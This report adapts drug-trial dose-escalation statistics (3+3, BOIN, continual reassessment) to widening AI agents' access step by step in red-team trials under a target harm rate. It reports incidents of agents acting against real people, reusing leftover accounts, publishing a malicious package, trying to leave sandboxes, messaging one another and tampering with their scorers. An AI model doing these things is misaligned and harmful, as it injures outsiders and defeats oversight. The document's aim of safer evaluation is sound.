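# Raising AI access step by step in red-team trials under a target harm rate

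## What a step-by-step access trial is

A step-by-step access trial tests an AI model for harmful behaviour. The evaluators start the model with few tools and permissions, measure how often its work ends in harm, and widen its access only while that rate stays within a limit they fixed beforehand. The trial is a form of red-teaming, which the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University describes as an interactive, iterative process in which testers try to break a system to learn how well its defences hold. Its statistical methods come from early drug trials, in which doctors must raise the dose of a new medicine before anyone knows which dose will do serious harm.

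Step-by-step access trials are needed because evaluators can learn little from conversation alone about how a model would behave with a terminal, a password or an internet connection. At some point they have to give it real access, and then the test itself can do damage. In July 2026, testers at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately gave AI agents (models that work through many steps with software tools) access to the internet. According to the institute's *Incident Report* (2026), agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. AISI now expects evaluators to justify internet access, which used to be the default in cyber tests.

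Complete isolation also has a drawback, since an isolated model may never show the behaviour that matters. Diario TI's *Proponen evaluar agentes de IA sin convertir a terceros en parte* reports a compromise proposed by the writer Ava Callegari. Evaluations would begin with simulated networks and synthetic targets, move on to monitored environments with authorised destinations and decoy data, and reach external systems only in exceptional cases. A step-by-step access trial adds a numerical condition for moving from one stage to the next.

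### The parts of a trial

An *access level* is one step in an ordered series of tools, permissions and removed safeguards, and corresponds to the dose in a drug trial. A *run* is one attempt by a model at one task, at one access level. Evaluators usually count runs. A *harm event* is an outcome, defined before the trial, that counts against the access level. Drug researchers call the equivalent a dose-limiting toxicity. The *target harm rate* is the share of runs that the trial's owners have agreed may end in a harm event at the access level they finally choose.

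Write $R_k$ for the true probability that a run at level $k$ ends in a harm event, and $\theta$ for the target harm rate. The trial is a search for

$$k^* = \max\{k : R_k \le \theta\},$$

the *highest tolerable access*. Its counterpart in medicine is the maximum tolerated dose, which Wheeler, Mander and colleagues (2019), in *How to design a dose-finding study using the continual reassessment method*, define by the proportion of patients in whom investigators will accept a dose-limiting toxicity. They also point out a choice that the formula above settles. Some drug trials pick the dose whose estimated risk lies closest to the target, even if it lies slightly above, while more cautious ones accept only doses at or below it. The formula takes the cautious side.

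Evaluators can't observe $R_k$ directly. They see only how many harm events occur in each *cohort*, a group of runs made at one access level before they decide whether to raise, hold or lower that level. Suppose the target is 10% and a cohort of ten independent runs produces one harm event, so the observed rate matches the target. But if the true rate were 20%, a cohort of ten would show at most one harm event about 38% of the time. Evaluators who treated the observed rate as the true rate would often be *overshooting*, or running the trial at a level whose true harm rate is above the target.

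Small cohorts provide weak evidence, so it helps to use results at one access level when estimating the harm rate at another. Evaluators can do this with a *working model*, a simple curve linking access level to harm rate, which they use for decisions without assuming it is exactly true. The curve starts from a *skeleton*, their initial guesses of the harm rate at each level. The continual reassessment method, named in the title of Wheeler and colleagues' paper, is the best-known drug-trial design of this kind.

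*Early Intravenous Beta-Blockade with Esmolol in Adults with Severe Traumatic Brain Injury* describes a small step-by-step hospital trial of a heart drug. The plan was for seven dose levels and up to 24 participants in cohorts of three. The target was a 10% rate of dose-limiting toxicity, with two percentage points of leeway. A management group decided on the next dose after each cohort, and a safety rule barred any increase between the first cohort and the second.

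The same logic can apply to an agent already in use. A *promotion rule* is a stated condition for giving such an agent wider permissions.

### Harm inside the test and harm to outsiders

What counts as a harm event depends on what the owners fear. CSET advises starting with a threat model, which describes the system, its privileges, the people around it and the ways it could fail. For a company's AI assistant that can read and send email, the harm event might be obeying a hidden instruction to forward private data. Red teams usually summarize their results with the attack success rate, the proportion of tests that the system fails. A harm rate in an access trial is the same kind of figure, reported for a particular access level.

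According to Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*, three US agencies (NIST, the NSA and CISA) published voluntary practices in October 2026 that define a "control incident". The term means a significant action by a highly capable agent that breaches the limits on its task or on human oversight, without direction from an operator or an adversary. Red-teamers often play the adversary, so a trial that counted only control incidents would leave out the failures its testers provoked.

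Where the harm occurs matters even more in setting the target. Some harm events stay inside the test environment. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Tests Whether AI Agents Can Be Tempted To Go Rogue* (2026) reports that in Anthropic's Siren test, an agent that breaks out of its sandbox (the closed environment meant to hold it) enters a second sandbox with no connection to the real world. Such an escape injures no one and the evaluators learn from it, so they can set a fairly high target.

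A low rate is less reassuring when the harm falls on outsiders. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* describes Anthropic's review of more than 141,000 cybersecurity evaluation runs, which found three cases of models reaching real systems. In one, real machines downloaded and ran a malicious package that a model had published. If each case was a single run, the rate is about 0.002%. At that rate, a trial of a hundred runs would have roughly one chance in 500 of including even one such case, so a trial of ordinary size could not measure this risk by counting cases.

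Drug regulators also distinguish between patients and healthy volunteers. Wheeler and colleagues report that trials often set the tolerated rate of dose-limiting toxicity between 20% and 35%, depending on the disease and the patient's alternatives. Healthy volunteers have no disease to treat, and the European Medicines Agency (EMA) considers it inappropriate to search for the maximum tolerated dose in them. Its *Guideline on strategies to identify and mitigate risks* for first trials in humans calls for dosing to stop after one serious adverse reaction in one volunteer. A software maintainer whom an agent tries to deceive is in a worse position than a volunteer because the maintainer never agreed to take part. This suggests that an access trial needs a target harm rate for contained events and, separately, a barrier to protect outsiders and a rule that stops the trial at the first breach.

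### The five-level ladder

The ladder used from here on has five levels. Each one includes everything below it.

| Level | What the model can use | An outcome that might count as a harm event |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Conversation only | It gives a tester working instructions for an attack |
| 2 | Code execution without a network | It tampers with the program that scores its work |
| 3 | Read-only access to approved sites | It smuggles private data out in the address of a page it requests |
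| 4 | Write access to a staging system (a working copy of a service, kept apart from its users) | It deletes records that its task did not concern |
| 5 | Live credentials and open internet | It uses a real account to deceive a stranger |

Five is an ordinary number of steps. In a review of 197 early drug trials cited by Wheeler and colleagues, the median was five dose levels, with a range of two to twelve. The step from level 1 to level 2 also has some support in official guidance. *Securing AI testing environments* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026) classes testing as higher-risk when the model has access to code execution, tools, credentials or networks, or when the testers have reduced its safeguards.

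Real arrangements can fall between levels. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* describes a set-up somewhere between levels 2 and 3, with browsers, code environments and a store of cached web pages but no live connection. This isn't a problem for a trial as long as its owners record exactly what each level includes and which safeguards it removes. If one step both opens the network and switches off a misuse filter, the owners can't tell which change caused a later rise in harm.

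A model's actual access may also differ from its assigned level. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*, OpenAI left a few connections in its training environments for logging and authentication, and its red-teaming agents found weaknesses in almost all of those services that gave limited internet access. Such weaknesses could give a run labelled level 2 access closer to level 5. Pharmacologists similarly distinguish dose from exposure, which is how much of the drug actually reaches the body. The EMA asks investigators to judge against the highest exposure in any one subject, because an average would hide it. The equivalent in an access trial is to check each run's network logs and credentials before assigning its result to a level.

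Access can be ordered by autonomy as well as by tools. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) ranks agents in five levels by the user's role. From lowest autonomy to highest, the user is an operator who directs the work, a collaborator, a consultant, an approver of consequential actions, and an observer who can only switch the agent off. The paper distinguishes autonomy from agency, which depends on tools. An agent with only a calculator can run all day unsupervised (high autonomy, low agency), while an agent with a browser and a terminal can stop to ask before every step. *VITAL* (2026), a framework for AI agents in drug development, likewise assigns a base risk that rises with autonomy, up to systems that update their own decision logic, but its risk assessment also considers reversibility, auditability and the possible effect on patients.

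An access trial therefore has at least two settings, the user's role and the agent's tools, and if both change at once, it is hard to tell which one caused the result. The simplest way to avoid this is to keep the user's role constant and change only the tools. A change in supervision doesn't always justify a separate step anyway. Feng and colleagues observe that an agent that needs just one easy approval to do something risky is nearly as risky as one that needs none.

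In this report, "access level" refers to what the model can reach. In AI policy, the term can also mean how much of a model outside evaluators may see, from its outputs alone to its full internal workings, as in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026).

### Why this is not a capability test

An access trial measures how often harm follows when a model gets a given set of tools, so runs without harm count as much as runs with it. A capability test instead measures what a model can do at its best. Evaluators remove obstacles, and a single success in many attempts can be enough to show that the model has the capability. AISI's July test was a capability test, which is why its staff had switched off the developers' misuse filters.

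What a model can do may differ greatly from what it tries to do. Siren puts models in deliberately weakened sandboxes that they can leave, and measures how often they try. ETV Bharat reports that recent Claude models looked or reached outside in 21–32% of cases, but in about 2% or fewer when the system prompt described the sandbox and its rules. The models were presumably equally capable in both conditions.

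The order of testing also differs. Feng and colleagues propose measuring autonomy by starting the agent with no user help and adding help until it reaches a set pass rate. This is an efficient way to find out what an agent can do alone, but a trial of harm run in that order would start with the least supervised setting, before anyone had evidence that it was tolerable.

### What carries over from drug trials, and what strains

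Much of the procedure for first-in-human drug trials applies directly to AI access trials. EMA expects the protocol to state the starting dose, the size of the steps and the maximum dose before anyone receives the drug. Staff normally dose one subject first in each cohort and review the data before dosing the rest, then review the data again before the next cohort. Investigators may not repeat a dose level that has triggered a rule against further escalation. An AI team could adopt all of these rules now, doing one run at a new access level and reading its full transcript before starting the other runs.

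The purpose of dose-finding trials transfers less neatly to AI access. *Experimental designs for phase I and phase I/II dose-finding studies* gives such designs two aims, to treat few patients at doses that are too high and few at doses that are too low. A patient given too little of a cancer drug loses a chance of benefit, whereas a run with too little access loses only computing time and some information. This is a reason to raise access more slowly than oncologists raise doses. Tang, Yang and colleagues (2026) write in *TrialDesignBench* that Project Optimus, the US Food and Drug Administration's reform of dose selection for cancer drugs, has made many earlier designs obsolete, so an AI evaluator who copies an older protocol may be adopting a design that oncologists are abandoning.

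The order of the levels is the most serious problem in applying dose-finding methods to access trials. Most of these methods assume that the probability of harm rises with every step, as *A web tool for designing and conducting phase I trials* states formally. Each access level includes those below it, so the list of possible harms does grow with every step, but harm may not necessarily become more frequent. AISI's investigators saw good reason to think that near-impossible tasks push models towards more transgressive solutions, and a task can be near-impossible because the model lacks a tool it needs. Granting the tool could then lower the harm rate. In Siren, a few rules in the prompt changed the rate about tenfold with no change to the sandbox. If wording can matter that much, a level has to specify the prompt as well as the permissions.

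A drug's chemical formula stays the same throughout a trial, but a developer can update a model overnight, and evaluators will want to fix a prompt or a monitor after a bad cohort. Each change replaces $R_k$ with a new unknown that the earlier counts do not estimate. Similarly, under the autonomy certificates that Feng and colleagues propose, a new tool, model or environment can invalidate the certificate, and the developer must then apply again, perhaps by a faster route if the change is minor. The strict approach in a trial is to freeze the system and return to a lower access level after any repair.

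Unlike tumours in a drug trial, red-teamers learn how the trial works. A red-teamer who has spent a week at level 2 arrives at level 3 with better attacks, so some of the extra harm seen at level 3 will be due to practice, and level 2 will have passed against testers who were still learning. A fixed set of attacks would remove this effect. However, according to CSET's survey of red-teaming tools, fixed sets are convenient and repeatable but can miss behaviour that emerges over several exchanges, and they don't include new methods of attack unless a developer updates them. One compromise is to retry the best attacks from the higher level on the lower one.

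Finally, runs can affect one another, whereas one patient's side effects do not ordinarily cause another's. This can happen whenever runs have a *shared deployment*, meaning the same live environment, memory, credentials or message channels. In AISI's test, later agents found and used accounts that an earlier one had left behind. Homeland Security Newswire's *AI Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* reports that in OpenAI's July tests, about 1,200 agents meant to work separately were exchanging messages. Statisticians measure how alike the outcomes in a group are with the *intra-cluster correlation*, which is 0 when they are unrelated and 1 when they are all the same. When it is near 1, a hundred runs give little more information than one, and a cohort with no harm events is much weaker grounds for raising access than its size suggests.

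## Statistical theory: rules and working models for raising access

After each cohort, the owners of an access trial have to raise, hold or lower the access level. Drug statisticians make the same decision about doses in three main ways. They apply a fixed rule to the number of harm events (the 3+3), compare the observed harm rate with boundaries derived from the target (an interval design), or fit a curve to the results from every level (the continual reassessment method). The examples use a target harm rate of 5% and assume that runs do not affect one another.

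### The 3+3 rule

The 3+3 is the oldest of these methods and still the most common. *Phase I clinical trial designs in oncology*, a review of cancer trials from 2020 to 2022, found it in 74% of them, down from 88% in an earlier review. In an access trial it would work like this:

1. Make three runs at the current level.
2. If none ends in harm, go up one level. If two or three do, stop. If exactly one does, make three more runs at the same level.
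3. If none of the extra runs ends in harm, go up one level. Otherwise stop.

When the trial stops, its owners recommend the next level down. *escalation*, Brock's guide to a software package for dose-finding trials, also describes a stricter version in which the trial steps back down until six patients have received the recommended dose.

The chance of passing a level follows directly from the rule. If the true harm rate is $p$, three harmless runs have probability $(1-p)^3$. The other way to pass is to have exactly one harm event in the first three runs, with probability $3p(1-p)^2$, and then three harmless runs. Together these give

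$$P(\text{pass}) = (1-p)^3 + 3p(1-p)^5.$$

| True harm rate | Chance of passing |
|---|---|
| 1% | 99.9% |
| 5% | 97% |
| 10% | 91% |
| 20% | 71% |
| 30% | 49% |
| 50% | 17% |

A level with twice the target rate therefore passes nine times in ten, and the error grows over a series of levels. Suppose the true harm rates at the five levels are 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 20%, so that level 3 is the right one to recommend. Multiplying the chances of passing each level shows that the 3+3 would recommend level 3 in only about 9% of trials, level 4 in 26%, and level 5, which has four times the target rate, in 62%.

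The underlying problem is that the 3+3 rule doesn't include the target harm rate. *Systematic comparison of the statistical operating characteristics* puts the rule's effective target at about 20%. That may be acceptable for harm that stays inside a sandbox, but owners who want 5% can't specify it.

Trial designers could enlarge the cohort. A rule that required 16 harmless runs out of 16 would pass an access level with a 10% harm rate only 19% of the time. It would pass a level with a 5% harm rate 44% of the time, so it would reject a tolerable level more often than not. A better design needs to use the target harm rate explicitly and accumulate evidence over several cohorts.

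### Interval designs

Liu and Yuan (2013), in *Bayesian Decision-optimal Interval Designs for Phase I Clinical Trials*, set out the method now known as the Bayesian optimal interval design, or BOIN. The owners choose the target $\theta$, a lower rate $\phi_1$ at which they would want to raise access, and a higher rate $\phi_2$ at which they would want to reduce it. Liu and Yuan recommend defaults of 0.6 and 1.4 times the target, which here are 3% and 7%.

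The design then compares how well these three rates explain the data. If $m$ of $n$ runs at a level end in harm, the probability of that result under a true rate $\phi$ is proportional to $\phi^m(1-\phi)^{n-m}$. Setting the expressions for $\phi_1$ and $\theta$ equal and solving for $m/n$ gives the boundary for raising access, $\lambda_e$. Doing the same for $\theta$ and $\phi_2$ gives the boundary for lowering it, $\lambda_d$:

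$$\lambda_e = \frac{\ln\left(\frac{1-\phi_1}{1-\theta}\right)}{\ln\left(\frac{\theta(1-\phi_1)}{\phi_1(1-\theta)}\right)}, \qquad \lambda_d = \frac{\ln\left(\frac{1-\theta}{1-\phi_2}\right)}{\ln\left(\frac{\phi_2(1-\theta)}{\theta(1-\phi_2)}\right)}.$$

These formulas treat the three rates as equally likely at the start. The number of runs cancels out, so the same boundaries serve for the whole trial. At a 5% target they are about 3.92% and 5.95%. Access rises if the observed rate at the current level is at or below 3.92%, falls if it is at or above 5.95%, and otherwise stays put. The observed rate includes every run so far at that level:

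| Runs so far at this level | Raise access if harm events number | Hold at | Lower access from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 40 | 0 or 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 60 | 0 to 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 100 | 0 to 3 | 4 or 5 | 6 |

Evaluators can print this table before the trial and apply it without a statistician. They should still choose the cohort size carefully, because a single harm event leads to a hold only if the level has had between 17 and 25 runs. In a cohort of ten, one harm event is an observed rate of 10%, so access falls.

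If a level's true harm rate is 10%, a first cohort of 20 runs has a 12% chance of producing no harm and sending the trial up a level. The 3+3 would pass the same level 91% of the time, but much of the improvement over it comes from making more runs. BOIN holds the level after one harm event in 20 runs, but even that many runs hardly distinguish between true rates of 3%, 5% and 7%, which would produce this result with probabilities of 34%, 38% and 35% respectively.

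Low targets make it harder to tell harm rates apart. Liu and Yuan warn against putting $\phi_1$ and $\phi_2$ very close to the target because early drug trials have too few patients to distinguish such rates. At a 25% target, their default margins are ten percentage points either way, and the observed rate in 20 patients has a standard deviation of 9.7 points. At a 5% target, the margins shrink to two points, while the standard deviation in 20 runs is 4.9. It would take about 127 runs at one level to get the same ratio of standard deviation to margin as at the 25% target. An access team can probably do that many runs more easily than a hospital can recruit that many patients.

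Liu and Yuan prove that BOIN, with the three rates equally likely at the start, never raises the dose when the observed toxicity rate at the current dose is above the target. In the long run, it settles on a dose whose true toxicity rate lies between the two boundaries, if there is one. Otherwise, it keeps moving between the dose whose rate is just below that interval and the dose whose rate is just above it.

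An access ladder could easily have such a gap. Suppose harm is rare until the model gets write access, with true rates of 0.5% at level 3 and 20% at level 4. The trial would keep moving up after good results at level 3 and back down after harm at level 4. Liu and Yuan therefore add an elimination rule, which permanently removes a dose and all higher ones once there is more than a 95% probability that its toxicity rate exceeds the target. At a 5% target, four harm events in the first 20 runs would eliminate a level, but three would not.

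At the end of the trial, the observed harm rate may be lower at a higher access level. Level 2 might have one harm event in 20 runs (5%) and level 3 one in 40 (2.5%). Because the method assumes that harm never falls as the level rises, it pools the results and gives both levels a smoothed rate of 3.3% (two events in 60 runs). Liu and Yuan then choose the dose whose smoothed rate is nearest the target. Owners who want the highest tolerable access would instead choose the highest level whose smoothed rate is at or below the target.

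During the trial, BOIN uses only the results from the current level, so twenty harmless runs at level 2 don't affect the decision after the first cohort at level 3. This wastes information if the levels are closely related, but is a sensible precaution if level 3 gives the model a new kind of opportunity to cause harm.

### The continual reassessment method

In *Continual reassessment method* (1990), O'Quigley, Pepe and Fisher introduced a way to combine evidence across doses. They argued that a dose-finding trial can use a very simple working model, because the model's toxicity curve only has to be roughly right near the target.

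The usual choice is the power model. Write $\alpha_k$ for the skeleton's initial guess at level $k$. The model assumes that

$$R_k \approx \alpha_k^{\,a},$$

where $a$ is a single positive number to be estimated from the data. If $a=1$, the skeleton was right. Since every guess lies between 0 and 1, a larger $a$ lowers all the harm rates together and a smaller one raises them. One number therefore moves the whole curve, and a result at any level changes the estimates at all the others.

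Take a skeleton of 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 20%. To keep the sums short, allow only three values of $a$ and treat them as equally likely before the trial:

| Value of $a$ | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (worse than expected) | 10% | 14.1% | 22.4% | 31.6% | 44.7% |
| 1 (as expected) | 1% | 2% | 5% | 10% | 20% |
| 2 (better than expected) | 0.01% | 0.04% | 0.25% | 1% | 4% |
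| Average before any runs | 3.7% | 5.4% | 9.2% | 14.2% | 22.9% |

The original method starts at the level whose estimated harm rate is closest to the target, which here is level 2. A more cautious team would start at level 1.

Suppose the first 20 runs at level 2 produce no harm. If $a=0.5$, the probability of this result is $(1-0.141)^{20}$, or about 5%. It is 67% if $a=1$ and 99% if $a=2$. The three values of $a$ started out equally likely, so by Bayes' rule their new probabilities are these figures divided by their sum, or about 2.8%, 39.1% and 58.1%.

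The new estimate for each level is the average of its three possible rates, weighted by these probabilities. For level 4, this is

$$0.028 \times 31.6\% + 0.391 \times 10\% + 0.581 \times 1\% \approx 5.4\%.$$

The same calculation gives 2.7% at level 3 and 11.4% at level 5. Level 4 is now closest to the target, but level 3 is still untested. Most modern versions of the method don't allow raising access past an untested level, so the next cohort is tested at level 3.

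Now suppose one of 20 runs at level 3 ends in harm. A second update puts the probability of $a=1$ at about 84%. The estimated harm rates become 4.4% at level 3 and 8.7% at level 4, and the trial stays at level 3.

Other results in this second cohort would have led to different decisions. BOIN is included for comparison, and the last column shows a stricter version of the method that accepts only levels with an estimate at or below the target:

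| Harm events in 20 runs at level 3 | Estimate at level 2 | Estimate at level 3 | Estimate at level 4 | BOIN | Nearest to target | At or below target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4% | 1.2% | 2.8% | Raise | Raise | Raise |
| 1 | 1.8% | 4.4% | 8.7% | Hold | Hold | Hold |
| 2 | 2.4% | 5.6% | 10.7% | Lower | Hold | Lower |
| 3 | 4.1% | 8.0% | 13.7% | Lower | Lower | Lower |

The methods disagree when there are two harm events. The observed rate at level 3 is 10%, twice the target, but the working model estimates 5.6% because it also uses the harmless runs at level 2. An owner who picks the level with the estimated rate nearest the target would stay at level 3. The stricter version of this rule better fits the definition of the highest tolerable access, and in this example it matches BOIN in every row.

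Real trials allow more than three values of $a$. *Continual Reassessment and Related Dose-Finding Designs* (O'Quigley and Conaway, 2010) describes a version in which the logarithm of the exponent can be any number and has a bell-shaped prior distribution. Software then replaces the three-term sums with an integral, but the logic is the same.

#### Why trials forbid skipping

The power model's estimates can change sharply after a few good results. In the example above, 20 harmless runs at level 2 cut the estimate for level 5 from 22.9% to 11.4%. Those runs had no network, and nobody had tested how the AI behaves with live credentials, so the drop comes entirely from the assumed shape of the curve.

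Wheeler and colleagues describe this problem in a leukaemia trial with five doses and a target toxicity rate of 33%. After three patients had taken the lowest dose without serious side effects, the calculated dose for the next three was the highest. The investigators chose the middle dose instead, and one of the three patients had a dose-limiting toxicity. They eventually recommended the fourth dose, at which four of twelve patients had dose-limiting toxicities.

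*A web tool for designing and conducting phase I trials* gives an example in which the rule against skipping levels limits escalation twice. The target rate is 25%. After two patients at level 1 have no serious side effects, the estimates point to level 3, but the rule allows only level 2. After two more good results, the estimates point to level 4, but the rule allows only level 3. At level 3, one of four patients has a serious side effect, and the recommended level then matches the current one. The case against skipping is even stronger in an access trial, because each step may give the AI a different kind of power.

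#### Starting without a prior

Some versions use no prior distribution, only the trial's own data. They must start with a simple rule for raising access and switch to the working model after the first harm event, because until then the best-fitting harm rate is zero at every level tested.

Wheeler and colleagues report a trial of the cancer drug rViscumin that worked this way. The first ten patients, each on a higher dose than the one before, had no dose-limiting toxicity. The eleventh did, and the trial switched to using the working model to choose doses. Much later, after that event had influenced many dosing decisions, the safety committee reclassified it because it had resolved within a day. Access teams face a similar risk if they argue about what counts as harm after reading the transcripts.

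This approach also works poorly for low targets. At a true harm rate of 2%, the first event takes 50 runs on average, and until then the trial follows the simple climbing rule. Milder events can provide an earlier warning. O'Quigley and Conaway describe a design that grades side effects from 0 to 4. It raises the dose quickly while patients have only mild side effects, and more slowly when more serious ones appear, even if none is dose-limiting. An access trial could similarly raise access more slowly when a model probes a blocked address or drafts a deceptive message without sending it.

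### Calibrating the skeleton

The spacing between the skeleton's values usually matters more than whether level 4 is set at 10% or 12%. *A web tool for designing and conducting phase I trials* gives 12%, 20%, 21%, 22% and 36% as an unreasonable skeleton, because the three middle levels would be hard to tell apart. Wheeler and colleagues add that guesses too close together slow escalation, while guesses too far apart make it harder to settle on the right dose.

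In 2009, Lee and Cheung proposed a systematic way to set the spacing. The owners provide the number of levels, the target $\theta$, a guess at the right level, and a margin $\delta$. The *indifference interval*, from $\theta-\delta$ to $\theta+\delta$, contains the harm rates that the owners would accept as close enough to the target.

The algorithm gives the guessed level a skeleton value of exactly $\theta$. It then spaces the others so that, whenever the curve puts two neighbouring levels equally far from the target, their rates are $\theta-\delta$ and $\theta+\delta$. For the power model, this means

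$$\alpha_{k+1} = \alpha_k^{\,\ln(\theta+\delta)/\ln(\theta-\delta)}.$$

With a 25% target, a five-point margin and level 3 as the guess, the formula gives 8%, 16%, 25%, 35% and 46%, which is also the skeleton in the web tool's example.

That tool's recommended margin for ordinary drug trials is five percentage points, but this doesn't work for an access trial with a 5% target, because the lower end of the interval would be zero and the formula would fail. A margin of two points gives a skeleton of about 0.5%, 1.9%, 5%, 10.3% and 17.9%, close to the one in the worked example. A margin of one point gives values that are much closer together: 2.0%, 3.2%, 5%, 7.3% and 10.1%. The published advice on margins covers targets of 20% to 33%, so a team with a 5% target would need to run its own simulations.

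The prior distribution needs calibration too, because a very wide prior may favour the lowest and highest levels. *TRAFIC*, the statistical plan for an arthritis trial with five doses, describes a better approach, which adjusts the width until every dose has about the same prior chance of being the right one. The three-value prior in the worked example is good enough to show the arithmetic but not to run a trial, because it gives levels 2 and 4 no chance of being the right one. The level nearest the target is level 1 with $a=0.5$, level 3 with $a=1$, and level 5 with $a=2$.

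Researchers differ on how much these choices matter. The web tool's developers consider the method robust if the skeleton is reasonable. *Using Joint Models in Phase I Dose‐Finding Designs in Oncology* cites evidence that the values assigned to the doses can substantially affect the power model's performance. These views are compatible if badly spaced skeletons cause most of the loss in performance. *Calibration of Priors for Bayesian Model‐Based Dose‐Finding Trial Designs With Joint Outcomes* notes that trialists can fix the skeleton and tune the prior, or do the reverse. Tuning both calls for simulating several skeletons, each with a prior calibrated to it.

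### How a wrong curve can find the right level

The method can work even though no one expects harm from AI agents to follow a power curve, because it only has to identify one access level. Shen and O'Quigley showed in 1996 under what conditions it is guaranteed to do so.

Their condition, as O'Quigley and Conaway explain it, uses the value of $a$ that makes the working model reproduce a dose's true toxicity rate exactly. Each dose has such a value, and each value gives a curve across all the doses. If every one of these curves picks out the correct dose, the trial will settle on that dose given enough patients.

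On the example ladder, the curve picks out level 3 whenever $a$ is between about 0.89 and 1.16. This translates into a range of permitted true harm rates at each level:

| Level | Skeleton | True rates that satisfy the condition |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.5% to 1.7% |
| 2 | 2% | 1.1% to 3.1% |
| 3 | 5% | 3.1% to 6.9% |
| 4 | 10% | 6.9% to 12.9% |
| 5 | 20% | 15.4% to 23.8% |

These ranges are narrow for a team that is mostly guessing. If harm jumps from 0.5% to 20% when the model gets write access, the guarantee no longer holds.

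The condition is stricter than it needs to be. O'Quigley and Conaway give a 16-patient example with a target toxicity rate of 20%, in which the skeleton put the right dose at level 3. The true toxicity rates were 3%, 22%, 45%, 60%, 80% and 95%, so the right dose was level 2. The first six patients, three at each of the two lowest levels, had no toxicity, but two of the next three, treated at level 3, did. The method moved down to level 2 and stayed there. Its final estimate of the toxicity rate at that dose was 21.2%, with a 90% confidence interval from 7% to 39%.

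This example breaks the strict condition. A curve that fits the true rate at level 1 recommends level 3, and one that fits at level 3 recommends level 1. But these errors push the trial towards level 2, and a curve that fits there recommends staying. The example shows how a curve can be wrong almost everywhere and still lead to the right decision, though it proves little about other cases. O'Quigley and Conaway also cite later work by Cheung that proves convergence under looser conditions, by accepting any dose whose toxicity rate falls within a given range.

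O'Quigley and Conaway explain that a more flexible curve with two parameters can produce erratic estimates. As the trial settles, nearly all new patients receive the same dose, and data from one dose can't determine two parameters. They suggest that a trial could support a second parameter by randomly assigning patients to the doses just above and just below the target.

Runs with too little access waste only computing time, so evaluators could keep making some runs at lower levels throughout the trial. The extra runs would help them fit a more realistic curve and check whether the lower levels are as safe as assumed.

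### When harm does not rise with access

All three methods assume that a higher level is at least as harmful as a lower one. The power model has this built in because its curve rises for every positive value of $a$. The 3+3 and BOIN rely on it whenever they move down a level in response to harm.

For cancer drugs the assumption is usually reasonable. O'Quigley and Conaway describe a simple model behind it, in which each patient has their own threshold dose and has serious toxicity only at or above it. The toxicity rate at any dose is then the share of patients whose threshold is at or below that dose, so the rate cannot fall as the dose rises.

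A model's behaviour may not have this structure. If an agent cheats at level 2 because it lacks something it needs for its task, level 3 could be less harmful than level 2.

As a result, the trial may stop too early. Suppose it starts at level 2 and two of its first 20 runs end in harm. In the three-value example, this raises the estimate for level 3 from 9% to 19%, and the trial moves down to level 1. The developer might never learn that level 3 was tolerable, though a cautious developer may accept that.

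The opposite error is more dangerous. Suppose the evaluators have made 20 runs at each of levels 2 and 3 and seen two harm events at level 2 and none at level 3. The power model can't represent a harm rate that falls as access rises, so it estimates rates of 2.9% at level 2 and 6.3% at level 3. Under the at-or-below rule, the trial would then return to level 2, the only level where the evaluators had seen any harm. Any procedure that assumes it is safe to return to a lower access level has the same weakness.

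Statisticians developed partial-order designs for trials of drug combinations, where a similar problem arises. Raising the dose of either drug should increase toxicity, but doctors may not know whether a high dose of drug A with a low dose of drug B is more toxic than the reverse. A partial-order continual reassessment method starts with several possible orderings, fits a curve under each, and uses the data to judge which ordering is most plausible.

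We can try the same approach on the example by giving equal prior probability to the normal order and to one in which levels 2 and 3 swap places. Under the swapped order, the skeleton assigns 2% to level 3 and 5% to level 2. The observed results are about 6.4 times as probable under this order as under the normal one, which raises its probability from 50% to 87%. The estimated harm rates under the swapped order are 2.4% at level 3, 5.6% at level 2 and 10.7% at level 4. Level 3 is now the highest level with an estimated rate at or below the target, which fits what the evaluators saw.

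The design can either select the most plausible ordering or average over all of them. *Bayesian Model Averaging for Partial Ordering Continual Reassessment Methods* (2024) develops the averaging approach. The skeleton still needs calibration, and the same paper found that skeletons built from an indifference interval performed more consistently than evenly spaced ones. *Design specification of Partial Ordering Continual Reassessment Method based on consistency conditions* (2024) addresses how to set up such a design so that it settles on the right combination.

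Partial orders are also useful when an access trial has more than one setting. Suppose an agent can have any of five levels of tools, with or without human approval of its actions. A team might expect both adding tools and removing approval to increase harm, but still not know whether supervised write access is riskier than unsupervised browsing. These two assumptions leave 42 possible ways to rank the ten combinations. The team would have to choose a few plausible rankings, and the method might fail if the true order was not close to any of them.

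An interval design can handle such a grid without ranking every combination. *A comparison of model-free phase I dose escalation designs* describes a version of BOIN for two drugs, which uses the same boundaries but can raise only one dose at a time. In an access trial, after a cohort with a low enough harm rate, the owners could either add a tool or remove an approval step, but not both.

These designs still need some assumptions about order, but evaluators can test them far more directly than doctors can. A patient can't take both a low and a high dose for the first time, whereas an AI model can attempt the same task at level 2 and level 3 from an identical starting state, as many times as the budget allows. If tasks that ended in harm at level 2 often end harmlessly at level 3, the owners should stop treating level 2 as a safe level to fall back to.

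## Statistical theory: limits on overshooting the target and harm that shows late

A trial that chooses the access level whose estimated harm rate is closest to the target can still exceed the target. The estimate is an average over many possible rates, so when it equals a 5% target, the true rate may be about as likely to be above 5% as below it.

In the worked example, after 20 harmless runs at level 2, level 4's estimated harm rate of 5.4% was the closest to the target. That estimate averaged a 58% chance that the rate was 1%, a 39% chance that it was 10%, and a 3% chance that it was 31.6%. There was therefore about a 42% chance that level 4's rate was at least twice the target, and the trial avoided that level only because the rules did not allow skipping levels.

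### Overdose control

Babb, Rogatko and Zacks proposed a direct remedy in 1998, called escalation with overdose control. The owners set a limit $\alpha$, known as the *feasibility bound*, on the probability of overshooting. On an access ladder, a level is open to the next cohort only if

$$P(R_k > \theta \mid \text{results so far}) \le \alpha.$$

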